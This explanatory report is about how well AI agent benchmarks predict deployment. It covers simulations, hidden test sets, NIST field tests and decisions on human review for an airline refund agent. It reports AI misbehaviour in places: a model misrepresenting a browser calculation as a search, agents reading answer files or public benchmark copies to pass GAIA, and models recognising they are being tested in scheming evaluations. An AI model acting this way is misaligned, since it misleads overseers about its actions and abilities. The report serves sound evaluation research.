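| Version | Failures after a lost reply: benchmark | Failures after a lost reply: deployment | Failures with a stale record: benchmark | Failures with a stale record: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

For lost replies, the benchmark puts the versions in the right order but predicts half the true failure rate. For stale records, the version with the best score does worst in deployment. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings as

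ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Here it is 1 for lost replies and −0.5 for stale records. A correct ranking is enough to choose between the versions, but the airline needs accurate rates to decide whether any of them is good enough to deploy.

### Rankings on hidden tasks and at a bank

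In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions instead of by their average score. Part of their evidence comes from a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning tasks, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams, although hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. On the execution tasks, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, too wide to support a firm conclusion.

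Patel and colleagues would drop their concern about ordinary leaderboards if such correlations generally reached 0.85. The contest compared one test with another, so we can't tell from it how well any of the agents would perform in deployment.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a customer-service agent that had already dealt with real customers at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. For each version, the study took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones, in which one program played the customer and another supplied the tools' replies. A language model then graded all the conversations on the same five criteria.

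The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. Not every simulator is useful, since a simpler one, built by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version last. Even the better simulator's customers were much wordier than real ones. Only 22.4% of its conversations contained 50 or fewer words from the customer, compared with 89.0% of real conversations.

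Nubank later used the simulator to choose a replacement for the model behind its card-management agent. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the procedure found a better agent, but weaker evidence that the simulated scores were accurate, because the live test did not include the candidates that the simulator rejected. The chosen model had also failed one simulated criterion 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model it replaced, and the team revised the chosen model's instructions before the live test.

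The simulator replaces the bank's own systems, so it does not test slow replies, faults in those systems or the lasting effects of an action. Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

### OpenAI's forecasts of its own models

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested predictions of misbehaviour rates as well as rankings. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. A grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the new model's release, the same grader examined real conversations with it. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

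When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test is a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. On the subset of categories where it could be compared with the simulation, it was right 54% of the time, against 92% for the simulation. Resilience benchmarks also consist largely of difficult cases, so they may be similarly poor at predicting changes in deployment.

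Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others and any method that identifies the common ones will achieve it. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. They were more accurate mainly for misbehaviours whose rates had changed.

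The largest error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the test software on its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in deployment, so the conversations could not have caused the error. If the test software had matched the deployed software perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

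Simulating an agent's environment is hardest when the agent uses many tools. In a separate experiment on coding agents inside OpenAI, a language model simulated the tools' replies. A second model, given a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services. Access to the original run also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, which the researchers say often lead models to misbehave.

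Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work, because they don't have access to the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### A government field test

NIST has compared scripted tests of AI applications with use by people. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. In the scripted test, each application received a fixed list of prompts. In the field test, people wrote their own requests and continued until they had what they needed. NIST describes these as "pseudo-real world conditions", so the field test only approximates deployment.

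NIST (2025) publishes example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The table averages the scores for the five questions that annotators answered in both kinds of test.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Television guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The scripted prompts made the travel planner look safer than it was in the field and the meal planner look riskier, so no single correction factor would convert scripted scores into field scores. The meal planner may have looked riskier partly because its eight prompts combined difficult demands, including a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a preference for raw food. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task, and three examples from a pilot are too few to show how large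 the gap between scripted and field scores usually is.

None of these studies compares test results with deployment results separately for each type of disturbance, such as lost replies or stale records. They give some reason to trust a realistic simulation for choosing between systems, but less reason to trust its failure rates. It is still an open question whether an agent's score for handling injected faults predicts how it handles real ones.

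### Three leaks in GAIA

A benchmark that predicts performance in deployment well when it is new can stop doing so. One cause is that agents get access to the answers. Princeton's reliability researchers found three ways their own test software had allowed this on GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark described earlier.

The most direct leak came from each task's input file, which held both the question and the correct answer. The software passed only the relevant part to the agent, but the agent could open the folder containing the whole file. The researchers closed this route completely by removing the answers from the file.

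The benchmark's name also leaked. Many tasks include an attachment, and the software gave the agent the attachment's full file path, which contained "gaia-benchmark". The agent could learn from this that it was taking a well-known test and what to search for, but not the answer. The researchers removed the name from the path, but an agent may still recognise a question from its training data.

The web was the remaining source of leaked answers. Many GAIA tasks require browsing, and in many cases agents went straight to a public copy of the benchmark and looked up the answer. The researchers blocked common sites that host GAIA, but they could not block browsing altogether without making those tasks impossible, so agents could still use a copy on a site that was not blocked.

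During the same audit, they also found faults that had lowered scores. For example, the agent had failed every task with a spreadsheet attached because a software component was missing. Since the leaks raised scores and the faults lowered them, one can infer little about a model from a change in its GAIA score after the repairs.

A designer can check for leaks by planting a false answer. In the refund task, the designer could add a file to the agent's environment that lists the correct refund as $310 when the fare is $240. An agent that pays $310 has read the file and trusted it over the booking.

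### Other ways a benchmark ages

Developers may train on the kinds of fault that a benchmark contains, but this does not always make the scores meaningless. Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, trained a small model on misspelled requests, confusing lists of tools and misleading tool descriptions, but not on tool errors. The training closed about 27% of the accuracy gap that tool errors had caused, so some of the benefit carried over to a kind of fault that was not in the training.

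Models can also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The model also sometimes thought about being tested while it was working, without being asked. In alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming, it reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating it in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

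Conversations rebuilt from real use came much closer. On all three measures of test recognition, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in deployment. For the refund agent, this is a reason to start from real requests and to include plenty of runs where nothing goes wrong. If the first payment times out in every conversation, the agent can tell from the timeout that it is being tested.

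The software around the model also changes. If the airline's payment service starts to reject duplicate refunds, a task about lost replies no longer tests a risk the airline faces. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more over one model's life than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions and shifts in what users asked may both have contributed. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations at regular intervals for this reason.

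Finally, a benchmark can become so easy that it no longer separates systems. In the contest that Patel and colleagues describe, the 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores between them. Princeton's test of robustness to faults is near that point too, since many agents already have a perfect score.

### Keeping a benchmark useful

Designers can hide the tasks, generate new versions of them or replace them on a schedule. Each method makes it harder for others to repeat a result.

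| Method | What it protects against | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Leaked answers and training on the tasks | Outsiders cannot check the tasks or the grading |
| Generated variants | Memorised answers | Two systems may face variants of different difficulty |
| Scheduled renewal | Changes in software and in what users ask | Scores from different releases are not directly comparable |

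A private task set must be run by an organisation that developers trust. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). According to CDO Magazine, NIST supplies common data and scoring methods and keeps the test data from being used to train models. Private tasks still become outdated if nobody replaces them, even if whole families of disturbances are hidden, as suggested earlier.

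Rabanser and colleagues favour generated tests, in which a program renames fields, reorders replies or injects faults. For the refund task, the program could draw a new fare, passenger and failing service for each evaluation. The designer can limit the loss of reproducibility by giving every system the same variants and publishing the program and its random seed afterwards. But generated tests offer little protection against systems being trained on the fault types, because one rule may solve every variant.

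Lv and colleagues publish RealClawBench in numbered releases that never change, and they build each later release from newer logs using the same procedure. Each release comes with a record of the period its logs cover, the weights and how far demand has drifted. They also compared the first release with 11,638 later sessions that had contributed no tasks. Its mix of task categories matched these sessions slightly better than the original ones, with a divergence of 0.120 instead of 0.146, so user demand had not yet drifted away from that release.

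Renewing the benchmark's tasks makes progress hard to measure, because a lower score may come from harder tasks. To check for this, the airline can run its current agent on both the old and new releases. If that agent scores 90% on the old release and 80% on the new one, the new tasks are harder for it, and a new agent that scores 85% on them is an improvement.

### From a failure rate to a decision

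Earlier, the airline estimated that 6% of its refund requests would fail. At 10,000 requests a day, that is 600 failures. If checks catch 90% of them, 60 a day go unnoticed.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures cost and who does the checking. In the earlier example, 450 of the failures were unfinished refunds, which cost $5 each. Another 90 happened after timeouts and 60 involved stale records, and these cost $240 each. Suppose a clerk can review a request before payment for $1 and catches 90% of failures of each kind. The table compares four arrangements for one day.

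| Arrangement | Requests reviewed | Failures left | Cost of those failures | Cost including review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 600 | $38,250 | $38,250 |
| Review every request | 10,000 | 60 | $3,825 | $13,825 |
| Review requests with a timeout | 900 | 519 | $18,810 | $19,710 |
| Review requests with a timeout or stale record | 1,000 | 465 | $5,850 | $6,850 |

Reviewing every request leaves the fewest failures, but reviewing only those with a disturbance costs the least overall. Reviewing the other 9,000 requests would cost $9,000 and prevent 405 unfinished refunds, saving $2,025 in staff time. The airline might still choose to do it, because the $5 saved per refund doesn't include the annoyance to a customer who has to write again.

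The cheapest arrangement assumes that the airline can tell which records are stale, even though they produce no error message. If the airline can flag only timeouts, the total rises to $19,710 and reviewing everything becomes the better choice. Comparing each booking with its original source before payment could identify the stale records. This check could be worth up to about $7,000 a day, the amount the cheapest arrangement saves over full review.

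These conclusions also depend on how well the benchmark predicts deployment. If every failure rate were 50% higher in deployment, there would be 900 failures a day, but the four arrangements would rank the same. The assumed rate at which reviewers catch errors is less secure. Clerks who approve hundreds of correct refunds in a row may start to miss the wrong ones, and a clerk who reads the same stale record as the agent will make the same mistake. The airline can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the review queue.

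Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish automation from assistance. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful when a person approves its work, yet unacceptable when its output is used without review. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. They also warn that developers can optimise for such scores without fixing the underlying faults, so passing should be necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

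### Limits on severe harm

Severe harms, such as disclosing a passenger's medical details, need the separate limit described earlier. Applying the airline's limit for wrong payments, one in 1,000 requests, to these disclosures would allow almost ten a day.

Suppose the airline accepts at most one such disclosure in 100,000 requests. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 test runs without a disclosure to support the claim that the rate is this low. It handles that many requests in a month, but if it tested on live requests, any harm would fall on passengers. Relying on a forecast instead would also be risky, since OpenAI's largest forecast error was a factor of 21, for a rare behaviour.

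It is better to add protections outside the model that make the harm impossible or nearly impossible. If the booking tool never returns medical notes, the agent cannot disclose them from that source. If the payment service refuses a second refund for the same booking, the agent cannot pay twice. The airline then has to test these protections, which is easier than testing the model because they follow fixed rules. If the airline cannot build a protection against a severe harm, the agent should need a person's approval for every action that could cause it.

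### What the rules and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Developers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

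The article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology authorities, but it sets no pass mark. A developer who follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. The Act's duties take effect in stages that depend on the type of system, so a developer has to check the current legal text for the applicable date. The refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, because the Act's list concerns uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

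In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) covers the statistical side of evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that the agency has asked for public comments on automated benchmarking of language models.

NIST released a manual in September 2026 for planning tests that involve people, which sets out the components of an evaluation like its pilot. A broader standard on testing and validating AI systems is at an earlier stage. In 2025 NIST invited comments on an outline, which it intends to be a framework for choosing tests that suit a particular system and to fit alongside international standards.
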